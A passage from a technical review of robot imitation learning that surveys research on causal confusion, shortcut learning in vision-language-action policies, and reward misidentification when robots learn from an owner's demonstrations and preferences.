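Torne and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach to the adversarial method, training the policy to reproduce its past actions along with the future ones so that it would retain information about what it had already done. On four real tasks that required memory, such as replacing one mug with another, this policy succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy that received the history without this extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

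A policy can use its memory badly even when its successive actions are only weakly linked. Mark and colleagues tested diffusion policies on four tasks with a two-armed robot. Adding past images lowered the success rate from 40% to 25% on a task that involved putting two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl, and from 11% to zero on one that involved searching drawers for a key. The past images helped somewhat on the other two tasks. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for another grasp when already holding marshmallows. Mark and colleagues describe this as replaying demonstrated sequences regardless of what the cameras currently show.

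Their own method uses a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as the first view into an opened drawer, and gives the robot those instead of the full history. It succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 32% for their version of past-action training and 13% for plain history. On drawer search, it still succeeded only a third of the time. As of 2026, robot arms can use memory on some tasks, but no general solution exists.

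### Grippers, drawers and the robot's own pose

Even without memory, a robot has a record of earlier actions in the position of its body. To demonstrate fetching a cup, the owner closes the gripper around the cup and then carries it to the table. The owner moves to the table because the gripper holds the cup, but a closed gripper also predicts that movement. The policy receives the gripper's state as a single clean number, whereas it has to find the cup in an image.

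*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this case on a real arm running π₀, a vision-language-action model. The task was to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. The experimenters made the gripper close too early, next to the cup, so that the body readings suggested a grasp but the camera images showed none. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm carried on to the goal without the cup. When the experimenters set the body readings to zero, it did so in 17 of 50 and otherwise went back to the cup. Li and colleagues call this "state-dominant bias" rather than causal confusion, but their experiment meets the test that matters for causal confusion, because intervening on the gripper changed the robot's behaviour. Setting the readings to zero also lowered success on ordinary runs from 70% to 40%, so the readings were also helping the robot do the task.

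The position of the whole arm can mislead a policy in the same way. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, taught a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none of 30 when the table was 72 cm or 90 cm high. When the researchers corrected only the policy's height reading, by the amount the table had moved, the robot succeeded in every trial at both heights. It had tied its movements to the absolute height of its hand, because the table had stood at the same height in every demonstration. Removing the body readings worked almost as well, provided the robot had wide-angle cameras on its wrist.

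Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, investigated when this reliance does harm. Policies that received body readings as well as images did 15.8% worse than policies with images alone. In a simulated assembly task, the researchers ran an image-only policy but replaced ten steps at a time with steps from a policy that also had body readings. This did little harm during a steady movement but clear harm when the robot had to change what it was doing, for example to find the part it was assembling. When a gripper closes, the image changes by only a few pixels, but the reading of how far the gripper is open goes from one to zero. The body reading is the more available feature in the sense of the previous section, and learning favours it. Lu and colleagues got better results by weakening the training signal to the body readings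 around those changes of movement. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) also raises the question of whether a robot's starting pose can determine which kind of action it selects.

An open drawer can be a similar trace outside the robot's body. Suppose an owner always opens the cutlery drawer and then takes out a spoon. In the recordings, an open drawer predicts a reach for a spoon. The owner reaches because they want a spoon, but no sensor records that. If a child leaves the drawer open, the robot may fetch a spoon nobody asked for. This example is hypothetical. The drawer-search experiment by Mark and colleagues tested memory, not whether an open drawer triggers the wrong task.

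### Is it only distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures are ordinary distribution shift made worse by feedback, and that it is a mistake to explain them in terms of causes. For example, when a robot car brakes when it shouldn't, that braking becomes part of its next input, which makes it more likely to keep braking.

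They argue that the confounder *Z*ₜ is not hidden in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, because the previous state and action are both observable. If nothing relevant is hidden, P(*A* | *X*) and P(*A* | do(*X*)) are the same, so there is no confounding in the technical sense. A flexible enough network would then learn the expert's policy by plain cloning, given unlimited demonstrations that cover every combination of circumstances. On this view, the trouble comes from too little data or too limited a network. Either one leaves the learner with some error, mostly involving features that predict actions well but change once the robot is in control.

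They also report that cloning does better on standard benchmarks than people had thought. From 25 demonstrations, it scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554. They also got reasonable results when they used stronger optimisation and different networks to repeat experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had found cloning to be weak.

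If they are right, the robot needs training data from the situations its own actions lead to. For a task of *T* steps and a policy that errs on a fraction ε of them, the worst-case total error grows as *T*²ε for cloning and as *T*ε for DAgger, which collects such data. With 100 steps and one error in a thousand, the bounds are 10 wrong steps per run for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger. Spencer and colleagues add that if the demonstrations already include every situation the robot will meet, at least occasionally, a simulator can show which of them deserve more weight, with no further help from the expert.

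Much of the evidence from other experiments supports them. DAgger with 1,000 queries nearly matched the expert on two of the three robots in the table above. In the mug task of Mark and colleagues, the policy with plain history caught up with their own method once it had enough demonstrations. In another task, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and Mark and colleagues trained its image-processing network to report how many buttons the robot had pressed. The count became more accurate on new expert recordings. On the robot's own runs, though, the count was 18% accurate, against 86% without the extra training, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Training the network to track the right variable didn't help because the network learned a way to count that worked only on expert recordings.

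But distribution shift doesn't explain everything. Zhao and colleagues moved the table for both of their policies, and only the policy with body readings failed. De Haan and colleagues got a better policy from the same demonstrations by removing an input. The damage from a shift depends on which features the policy uses, and Spencer and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe features that are predictive but unstable. The two sides largely agree on what goes wrong with traces of past actions, but they disagree about whether to call it causal and whether to add data or remove inputs.

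For a household robot, the difference between relying on a trace of the teacher's actions and relying on a nearby object, such as a bowl beside the cup, matters more than what the error is called. A robot that repeats its last action soon reaches situations where repeating it is wrong, so an owner who corrects it there supplies the missing data. But the bowl stays beside the cup whatever the arm does, so corrections in an unchanged kitchen don't show the robot whether the goal depends on the bowl or the cup.

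Cloning also performs poorly, even with unlimited data, when something the robot can't observe drives both the feature and the action. Spencer and colleagues agree that the problem is causal in this case. The badly measured glass cup of the previous section is one example, and the drawer is another. With more recordings, the robot could estimate more precisely how often an open drawer precedes a reach for a spoon, but it still wouldn't know whether the owner wants a spoon now. To find out, it needs an instruction or has to ask.

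Corrections are also hard to give. Spencer and colleagues point out that DAgger requires people to give quick commands while the robot is in control, which is demanding. A researcher can automate a thousand of these commands when the expert is a program, but an owner would have to give each one by hand.

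## Robots that rely on background and layout

The maker of a household robot can start with a vision-language-action model trained on a large pool of robot recordings, then fine-tune it (continue its training) on the owner's demonstrations. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that pretrained policies still tie their actions to the camera angle, the tablecloth or one side of the table, though some models do so far more than others. This happens even though the pool contains cups without bowls and bowls without cups, which one might expect to teach the robot to tell them apart.

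### Doing the wrong task well

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three pretrained policies the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three consistently picked up a coke can instead, a task from their training data.

A success rate doesn't distinguish robots that pursue the wrong goal from robots that are merely clumsy, so Xing and colleagues had people score a video of every trial. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly did the task that had accompanied the trial's scenery in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous (for instance, if it reached for a point between the two objects), and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, even if it then dropped the object. They call the average the degree of shortcut learning, and a high average is evidence of a wrong goal.

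Two other experiments suggest that robots had learned the wrong goals. Chen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned policy could select the wrong object and then track it accurately, even when that object was out of its usual place. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies followed unfamiliar instructions more successfully after the experimenters removed the familiar task's object from the scene. Removing the competing object would probably have made little difference if the robots had simply lacked the skill.

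### How a million recordings can lack variety

Many pretrained policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recordings from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that each contained far less visual variety than ordinary collections of photographs. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset. Because each laboratory records its own tasks with its own table and camera position, a policy can identify the task from the look of the table.

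Xing and colleagues put this into a formula. Let *u* be something the task depends on, such as the target object, and *v* something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size have no objects and no angles in common, and that object and angle are unrelated within each. The strength of the link between *u* and *v* in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

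*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety of objects and of angles in both sub-datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each laboratory has one object and one angle, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle identifies the object perfectly. If each has four equally common objects and four equally common angles, each entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third.

They also derive an upper bound that reaches zero once both sub-datasets cover the same objects and angles. This is too optimistic, because how often each object and angle appears also matters. Suppose one laboratory films a banana nine times in ten and uses the left camera nine times in ten, while the other does each only one time in ten. Both laboratories cover both objects and both angles, yet in 82% of recordings the left camera films the banana or the right camera films the other object. If object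 and camera were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

The controlled tests used a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. Half the training data paired one set of starting positions for the bowl with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different positions with another range. The test swapped the pairings. Widening each range of angles or bringing the two ranges closer together reduced shortcuts in all three policies tested, including π₀, which was pretrained on large robot datasets. More bowl positions helped the two policies that received a verbal instruction but not the one that received only images. As the data improved, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one.

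Greater variety could also hurt performance. When the researchers raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave every task its own angle, one policy's success on swapped pairings of task and angle fell to zero, because it had learned to identify each task by its angle.

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π₀ on a real arm with 20 demonstrations each for two tasks. A camera on the left filmed the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, and a camera on the right filmed it putting a snack bag on the plate. Both bags were on the table every time. In the test, the robot received each instruction with the view from the camera used for the other task.

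| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped views |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus synthetic images of each from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The percentages are rough because each condition had only ten trials, but the difference is large. Although the extra demonstrations with the third object never showed the snack bag from the left, they showed that a view from the left could go with more than one task, so the robot had to use the instruction to choose between them.

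In another experiment, a banana always appeared with a yellow tablecloth and the left camera, and a watermelon with a bare table and the right camera. Xing and colleagues used software to cut the fruits out of the images and paste each fruit into the other's scenes. Training on the edited images lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to about 0.25. They did not measure whether the arm then completed the task more often.

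### Why some models are more susceptible

Data is only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same demonstrations of two simulated tasks, with each task filmed from a different angle. They also swapped the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside the policy, while keeping the rest of the design. The results below come from the test in which the two angles differed most, after the researchers switched the tasks' camera angles.

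| Policy | Did the instructed task | Attempted the other task | Failed in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| π₀ | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π₀.₅ | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All four policies had about equally low success rates, but they failed in different ways. SmolVLA mostly failed without taking the shortcut, while π₀ went to the wrong bowl, the one that matched the camera angle, in 99% of trials. The measure is somewhat coarser than human scoring, because it counts a shortcut whenever the gripper first closes nearer the wrong bowl. Still, closing the gripper at random would not produce a rate that high.

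Model size and general ability did not predict which models would resist shortcuts. SmolVLA is much smaller than π₀, and the backbone with the best scores on standard vision-language tests produced a policy with a high shortcut rate. Pretraining on robot actions also made a difference.

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the shortcut without running the robot. Take a case *x* that combines the instruction for task A with the camera view that belongs to task B. Let *h*(*x*) be the network's internal state just before it produces an action, *c*_task the average state in ordinary examples of task A, and *c*_cue the average state in ordinary examples of task B. The action margin is

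*m*(*x*) = (‖*h*(*x*) − *c*_task‖ − ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*_cue‖) / ‖*c*_task − *c*_cue‖.

The double bars denote distance. At −1, the network is in its usual state for the instructed task, and at +1, it is in the state that goes with the view. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, ranking by action margin closely matched ranking by shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83). An engineer can compute the margin by pairing recorded images with the wrong instruction.

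The researchers also used the margin to locate the shortcut. They blocked the part of the network that produces actions from drawing on the image, the instruction or another input, one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, information from the image pushed the internal state towards the task that matched the view. Later layers could use the instruction to push it back. This correction was strong in SmolVLA, but in the susceptible models it was weak or went in the wrong direction.

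### Task scrubbing step by step

As a remedy, Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which makes the images less useful for identifying the task during training. For each training example, the policy's visual pathway turns the camera images into a list of vectors. The method averages these vectors and passes the result to a small classifier, which predicts which task the images come from. If every demonstration of one task has a blue towel in the background, the classifier soon learns to identify the task by the towel.

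The total training loss is

*L* = *L*_action + *w* *L*_task,

where *L*_action measures how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one, *L*_task measures how badly the classifier guesses, and *w* sets the balance. Training adjusts the three parts of the system differently:

- The classifier changes so as to reduce *L*_task.
- The visual pathway changes so as to reduce *L*_action − *w* *L*_task. The minus sign comes from a step called gradient reversal, which flips the classifier's correction before passing it back.
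- The rest of the policy changes so as to reduce *L*_action.

The visual pathway therefore keeps changing the features the classifier has just learned to use. It can't discard the image, because the robot still needs it to find the cup. The instruction's wording stays the same throughout, so it becomes the more stable signal of which task to do.

During training, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below. But simple new classifiers trained on the finished visual features could still identify the task. Scrubbing had left the information in place and changed what the policy relied on. To check this, Gerigk and colleagues measured how far the internal state moved when only the instruction changed and when only the view changed. The instruction's share of this movement rose sharply with scrubbing.

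| Test and misleading cue | Policy | Success with swapped cues, before and after | Shortcut rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bowls, camera angle | π₀ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| Simulated bowls, camera angle | π₀.₅ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |
| Simulated block, background colour | π₀ | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% |
| Real cup, cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% |
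| Real cup, cup colour and towel | SmolVLA with an older backbone | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

In the real-robot test, the arm had to put a cup on the left or right target as instructed. In training, cups that went left were purple and had a blue towel behind them, while cups that went right were green and had no towel. When cup colour was the only cue, even the older-backbone policy followed it instead of the instruction in only 17.5% of trials, so the background seems to have caused most of the shortcut behaviour.

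The method is unreliable with π₀.₅. On the bowl tasks, one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success with the ordinary views dropped from 66% to 45%. The researchers also chose *w* by checking which value worked best on swapped cues. A manufacturer would need similar test cases from the owner's home, which a few ordinary demonstrations don't provide. All the tests involved only two tasks at a time.

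Penalising the network for attending to the image, a more direct approach, did worse. It raised the instruction's share of attention above 90%, but π₀ still took the shortcut in 68% of trials.

### Separating the task from the scenery

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to give the policy a description of the scene that leaves out the background. Their method, DILL, first trains two video encoders. One learns to give nearly the same output for a clip and for an altered copy with, for example, a new camera angle, wall or lighting. The other learns to recognise the alteration regardless of what the clip shows. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's description of the next few moments and uses that prediction to choose its actions. Training also discourages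 the policy's description of the present from including the information captured by the second encoder.

Kim and colleagues used the same kind of swapped-view test as Xing and colleagues.

| Training method | Success with swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 73% |
| Cloning with altered images added | 2% | 69% |
| Predicting the future with an ordinary encoder | 0% | 65% |
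| DILL without prediction | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 58% | 5% |

Adding altered images to plain cloning barely helped here, although synthetic views had worked well on the arm used by Xing and colleagues. Those views came from the exact camera position used in the test, which may explain the difference. The table also shows that DILL removes the shortcut by separating task from scenery, not through the lookahead in its name. Lookahead mainly improves success on the original pairings, from 50% to 66%.

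In an experiment with a real robot arm, Kim and colleagues filmed red targets only from the left and blue targets only from the right, then swapped the views. DILL raised the success rate from 29.7% to 80.2% and cut the shortcut degree from 47.2% to zero. A version of DILL that described only the present did equally well.

DILL's results on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with deliberate disturbances, are more mixed. It averaged 69.1% success when the camera, lighting, background or image noise changed, compared with 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best competitor. But OpenVLA-OFT handled new backgrounds better, at 93.6% against 70.0%. Its overall success rate across all seven kinds of disturbance was also higher, at 55.8% against 50.8%, largely because DILL's success fell to 2.9% when the instructions were rephrased. These figures cover only successes, so they don't show how often a robot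 pursued the wrong goal.

### One home as a training set

A single home has even less variety than a laboratory's sub-dataset. It has one kitchen, the robot's camera is always at the same height, and the kettle stays in one place. Each task also tends to happen in its own spot and at its own time of day. If the owner demonstrates making coffee at the counter in morning light and loading the dishwasher by the sink in the evening, *C* in Xing and colleagues' formula is close to zero. The view then identifies the task almost perfectly, so the robot gains little by learning to use the instruction. People can also add cues by accident. In one laboratory's recordings, Xing and colleagues found that background changes caused by human activity coincided with changes of task.

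*LangForce* (2026) shows how little an instruction can matter in such data. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. *APT* (2026) identifies an imbalance that makes this worse. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images, each with its own action, but only one instruction.

A robot trained in a single home will work in that same home, so relying on something that never changes there, such as the camera height, cannot do harm. The risk comes from relying on regularities that the household will break. People move bowls, change tablecloths and ask for a different cup, and a few demonstrations in a tidy kitchen include none of these changes.

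In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained policy on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or about 100 of putting plates in a rack, with each set recorded in a single environment. Standard methods succeeded 70–80% of the time in that environment but only 30–50% in changed scenes. Averaging the policy's weights from before and after fine-tuning raised success in changed scenes to over 60% for the plates and nearly 80% for the whiteboard. The results do not show what the robot was attempting when it failed, so they are evidence of fragile skill but give little evidence about whether it learned the wrong goal.

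Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, tested more directly whether robots had learned the goal by changing the instruction but not the scene. In one task, they fine-tuned the pretrained π₀.₅ on 80 real-world demonstrations of putting the right-hand of two cups in a box, then asked for the left-hand cup. In another, a simulated arm learned from 100 demonstrations to put a green mug on a plate and was then asked to use a red or blue mug instead.

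| Method | New mug colour | Left-hand cup |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Keeping the visual encoder close to its pretrained state | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, plus contrasting the two instructions | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The averaging method that made skills more robust in Yadav and colleagues' work had almost no effect here. On tasks with doors, Huang and colleagues observed that the robot still largely repeated the demonstrated movement regardless of the new instruction. Preserving the visual encoder restored the robot's ability to distinguish colours, but not its ability to tell left from right.

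The contrast step deals with left and right when the robot is already at work. The policy computes its movement twice, once for the old instruction and once for the new one, and exaggerates the difference:

*v* = *v*_old + *w*(*v*_new − *v*_old).

When *w* is above 1, this pushes the arm further from its trained habit than the new instruction alone would. Someone has to supply the old instruction for comparison, which is easy if the arm was trained on one task but harder if it was trained on fifty.

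An owner can also improve the data directly. The third-object experiment suggests demonstrating some tasks in more than one place, and more than one task in each place. If the owner sometimes takes a cup and sometimes a bowl from the same counter, the robot can no longer identify the task from the counter alone.

### When the owner cares about colour or place

Editing recordings by computer would spare the owner this work, and it can greatly improve success against new backgrounds. When Tong and colleagues tested π₀ on picking up a toy, its success rate fell from 40% in the familiar scene to 5% against a new background. A policy trained partly on restyled videos succeeded 85% of the time there. Adding more synthetic recordings didn't always help. In their cloth-folding tests, a robustness score based on prediction error was 60 with two synthetic recordings per real one, 37 with three and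 54 with four.

A more basic problem is that edited copies usually keep the original action, so the robot learns to ignore whatever was edited, even when it matters. Suppose an owner puts white mugs in the dishwasher and washes blue ones by hand because the glaze is delicate. If software recolours the mugs at random, the robot sees both colours go to both places equally often and can only guess where a mug belongs. A program that repaints the table may also paint over the coaster where the owner always wants the cup.

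Changing the colours of a whole image is probably safer than recolouring single objects, because a blue mug still looks different from a white one beside it after the whole image changes. DILL's training includes whole-image colour changes, and its robot could still tell red targets from blue ones.

In the real-cup experiment on task scrubbing, green cups always went to the right and purple cups to the left. The researchers counted any reliance on colour as an error because they had designed the task and knew that colour was not the goal. But an owner who sorts cups by colour could give the same demonstrations, so, as with the cup and the bowl, the demonstrations alone don't show which rule is intended. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background pattern may be a misleading cue in one setting and part of the task in another, and they suggest that future methods should decide case by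 case what to suppress. In a home, that decision depends on what the owner wants, which the recordings don't establish.

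## Inferring the wrong reward from an owner's demonstrations

To infer a reward function from demonstrations, a robot needs a model of how people demonstrate. If that model is wrong about the owner's attention, or if the reward function lacks a feature the owner cares about, the robot can infer the wrong weights even when the owner demonstrates carefully and sincerely.

### From demonstrations to weights

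Suppose a robot arm is learning to carry a mug of coffee across a table. At each moment it measures several features, such as the mug's distance from a laptop and how upright the mug is. The linear reward from the first section, with its weights now written θ, scores a whole trajectory like this:

*R*(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ) = θ · φ(τ).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature *i* along the trajectory τ, and *k* is the number of features. A positive weight means the owner wants more of the feature, a negative weight means the owner wants less of it, and a zero weight means the owner is indifferent to it.

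People don't demonstrate perfectly, and if the robot assumed that they did, a single wobble could rule out the true weights. Most methods therefore assume a demonstrator who chooses better trajectories more often, but not always:

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θ · φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β θ · φ(τ′)).

The sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have chosen, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and at large β the person almost always picks the best one. If there are only two routes and their rewards differ by 1, the person takes the better route 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of weights that make the recorded trajectories likely choices and lower the probability of the others.

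The denominator lets this method use information that behavioural cloning doesn't, because it includes what the owner could have done but didn't. If an owner takes a long way round a laptop when a shorter route was free, that suggests the owner wants laptops avoided. But the alternative routes don't help the method distinguish the cup from the spot beside the bowl, because while the bowl is in its usual place, the gripper is equally far from both on every route, taken or not.

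### Indifference or inattention

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a different ambiguity. An owner demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The owner wants the cup kept away from the laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard, so they concentrate on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything. The cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot later keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

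The standard model has one β for everything, so it assumes that the owner took equal care over every feature. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)).

Now θᵢ is how important feature *i* is to the owner, and βᵢ is how much care the owner took over it while demonstrating. The two appear only as a product, so different owners can produce exactly the same distribution of demonstrations:

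| Owner | Importance θ | Care β | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind about the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minds a great deal, but attended only to the cup | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minds somewhat, and took great care | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minds twice as much, and took half the care | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows show the laptop problem. The last two show that the trade-offs between features are also uncertain, even when the owner didn't completely neglect any of them. If an owner cares equally about the laptop and the table but finds one easier to control, the robot will infer that the easier one matters more.

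A robot that uses a single β resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the varying distances are evidence that the laptop's weight is close to zero, and more demonstrations of the same kind make it more certain. Besides distraction, an owner may demonstrate a feature poorly because it is physically hard to control while pushing the robot's arm, or because it rarely comes up, for instance when an obstacle stands at the edge of the table, out of the arm's way.

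This error is almost the reverse of causal confusion, since the robot drops a true cause of the owner's choices. The two errors can occur together. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same three researchers point out that after a few demonstrations, a robot's belief is misleading about the neglected features and also puts spurious weights on irrelevant ones. If the table holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, the mug may happen to pass unusually far from one of them, say the apple, in most of ten demonstrations. The robot could then keep its distance from the apple and ignore the laptop.

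Ignoring a feature during a demonstration doesn't always do harm. In one of the simulated tasks in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a demonstrator who ignored height above the table still produced trajectories that scored well overall, apparently because attending to the other three features kept the height reasonable too. But the robot can't tell from the recordings whether the neglect did harm, so Merker and colleagues have it ask, using a method called ASQ that a later section describes.

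### When the robot lacks the feature

So far, the laptop has been on the robot's list of features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the owner cares about something missing from that list. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close it stayed to the table, and whether it came within a set radius of the laptop. In some sessions, the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their body to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes, but the robot had no feature for the cup's distance from the person.

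The researchers wanted the robot to notice when it didn't understand. Their method treats β as unknown and infers it together with the weights:

P(θ, β | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) P(θ, β).

They call β the robot's situational confidence. The most probable β is high if some set of weights explains the demonstration well, and low if the demonstration looks random under every set. (They fix the overall size of θ to make values of β comparable, because doubling all the weights and halving β would change nothing.) A robot with low confidence in every set of weights can stop and ask, or disregard the demonstration.

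This worked when the feature was on the list and when it was clearly missing. When people tried to avoid the laptop, which was on the list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with high confidence. When they tried to avoid their own body, which was missing from the list, the robot's belief stayed spread over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

The researchers then repeated the body-avoiding task with the person in a different position. Some people's routes now also happened to stay clear of the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other people avoided their body but went straight past the laptop, and their demonstrations still produced low confidence.

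A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the robot compares a demonstration with 100 possible routes, 10 of which stay clear of the laptop, and the recorded route is one of those 10. If the person chose at random, the chance of seeing this route was 1 in 100. If the person was reliably avoiding the laptop, the chance was 1 in 10. The route is therefore ten times as likely under the laptop hypothesis with a high β as under random choice, even though the person never thought about the laptop. If the recorded route instead passes right by the laptop, someone reliably avoiding the laptop would almost never have chosen it, so only a low β remains plausible.

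Situational confidence thus measures how well the robot's best hypothesis fits the demonstrations, and it can be high even when the right feature is missing, because a correlated feature fits nearly as well. Combining all 12 demonstrations brought confidence back down because some people had gone past the laptop. In a home, the owner usually sits in the same chair with the laptop in the same place, so the robot may never see a route that contradicts its hypothesis. When the owner puts the laptop away, nothing in the learned reward stops the robot from carrying coffee where it could spill on their clothes.

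Giving the robot a longer list of features makes a missing feature less likely, but it also makes it more likely that something on the list will correlate with whatever is still missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the more expressive the robot's hypotheses are, the more easily one of them can explain a demonstration that was about something else.

Low confidence can be misleading too. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the arm's height at every step, so the best trajectory drops to the table immediately and stays there. Most people lowered the arm gradually, and the robot treated this as poor demonstrating. It had low confidence in the weights after a single demonstration, but inferred the right ones from all 12 together.

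Estimating confidence was still useful in a further study, in which 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct it while it was moving. Sometimes they were fixing the tilt of a cup when tilt wasn't among the robot's features. A robot that treated every push as explainable by its features changed the weights on those features instead. A robot that estimated its confidence in that explanation ended closer to the intended behaviour, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot did have the right feature, the two versions performed about equally well.

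### What happens when a robot optimises the wrong reward

In the demonstration experiments, Bobu and colleagues ran the inference on recordings, so the arm never acted on what they inferred about the laptop. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) also examined the behaviour that resulted from this kind of error. Its systems learned a reward, represented by a small neural network, from comparisons in which someone says which of two trajectories is better. The probability of each answer follows the formula above, with only those two trajectories in the denominator.

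The researchers used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to answer more than 52,000 comparisons. They then trained one policy by trial and error on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

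| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ranked more than 90% of new trajectory pairs correctly, but policies trained to maximise them scored high on the learned reward and low on the true one. Poor training can't explain this, because the bad policies scored higher on the learned reward than the good ones did.

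In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun because the network had learned a slight correlation between joint speed and reward in the training data. Suppose a learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.02 times the speed. If distances in the training data run from 0 to 1 and speeds from 0 to 5, speed contributes at most 0.1 and rarely changes which of two trajectories scores higher. But an arm that spins at a speed of 100 gains 2 points, more than it could gain by reaching the target. Optimisation favours high scores even at speeds far outside the training data, where no examples had corrected the weight on speed.

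The feeding robot's mistake involved a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In most of the training data, the spoon approached from in front of the face, and the network learned to reduce the signed difference between the two positions instead of the distance between them. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

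Tien and colleagues went on to vary the conditions one at a time:

- **Distractor features.** Joint angles and speeds play no part in Reacher's true reward. Taking them out of the network's input improved the behaviour drastically, and each additional one left in made it worse. In Feeding this didn't help, because the trouble lay in a relevant feature.
- **Noise.** Simulated users who sometimes gave the wrong answer, or skipped comparisons between two bad trajectories, led to much worse behaviour while test accuracy stayed high. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5% that had learned from less data.
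- **Partial observability.** When the reward network received no information about the food, success in Feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

The last result resembles that of the coffee cup experiment, where a feature was also missing. Without the food in its input, the network put more weight on the distance to the mouth and on joint movements unrelated to the task. The reward learner needed to observe the food because the preferences were partly about food, even though the policy didn't need to observe it.

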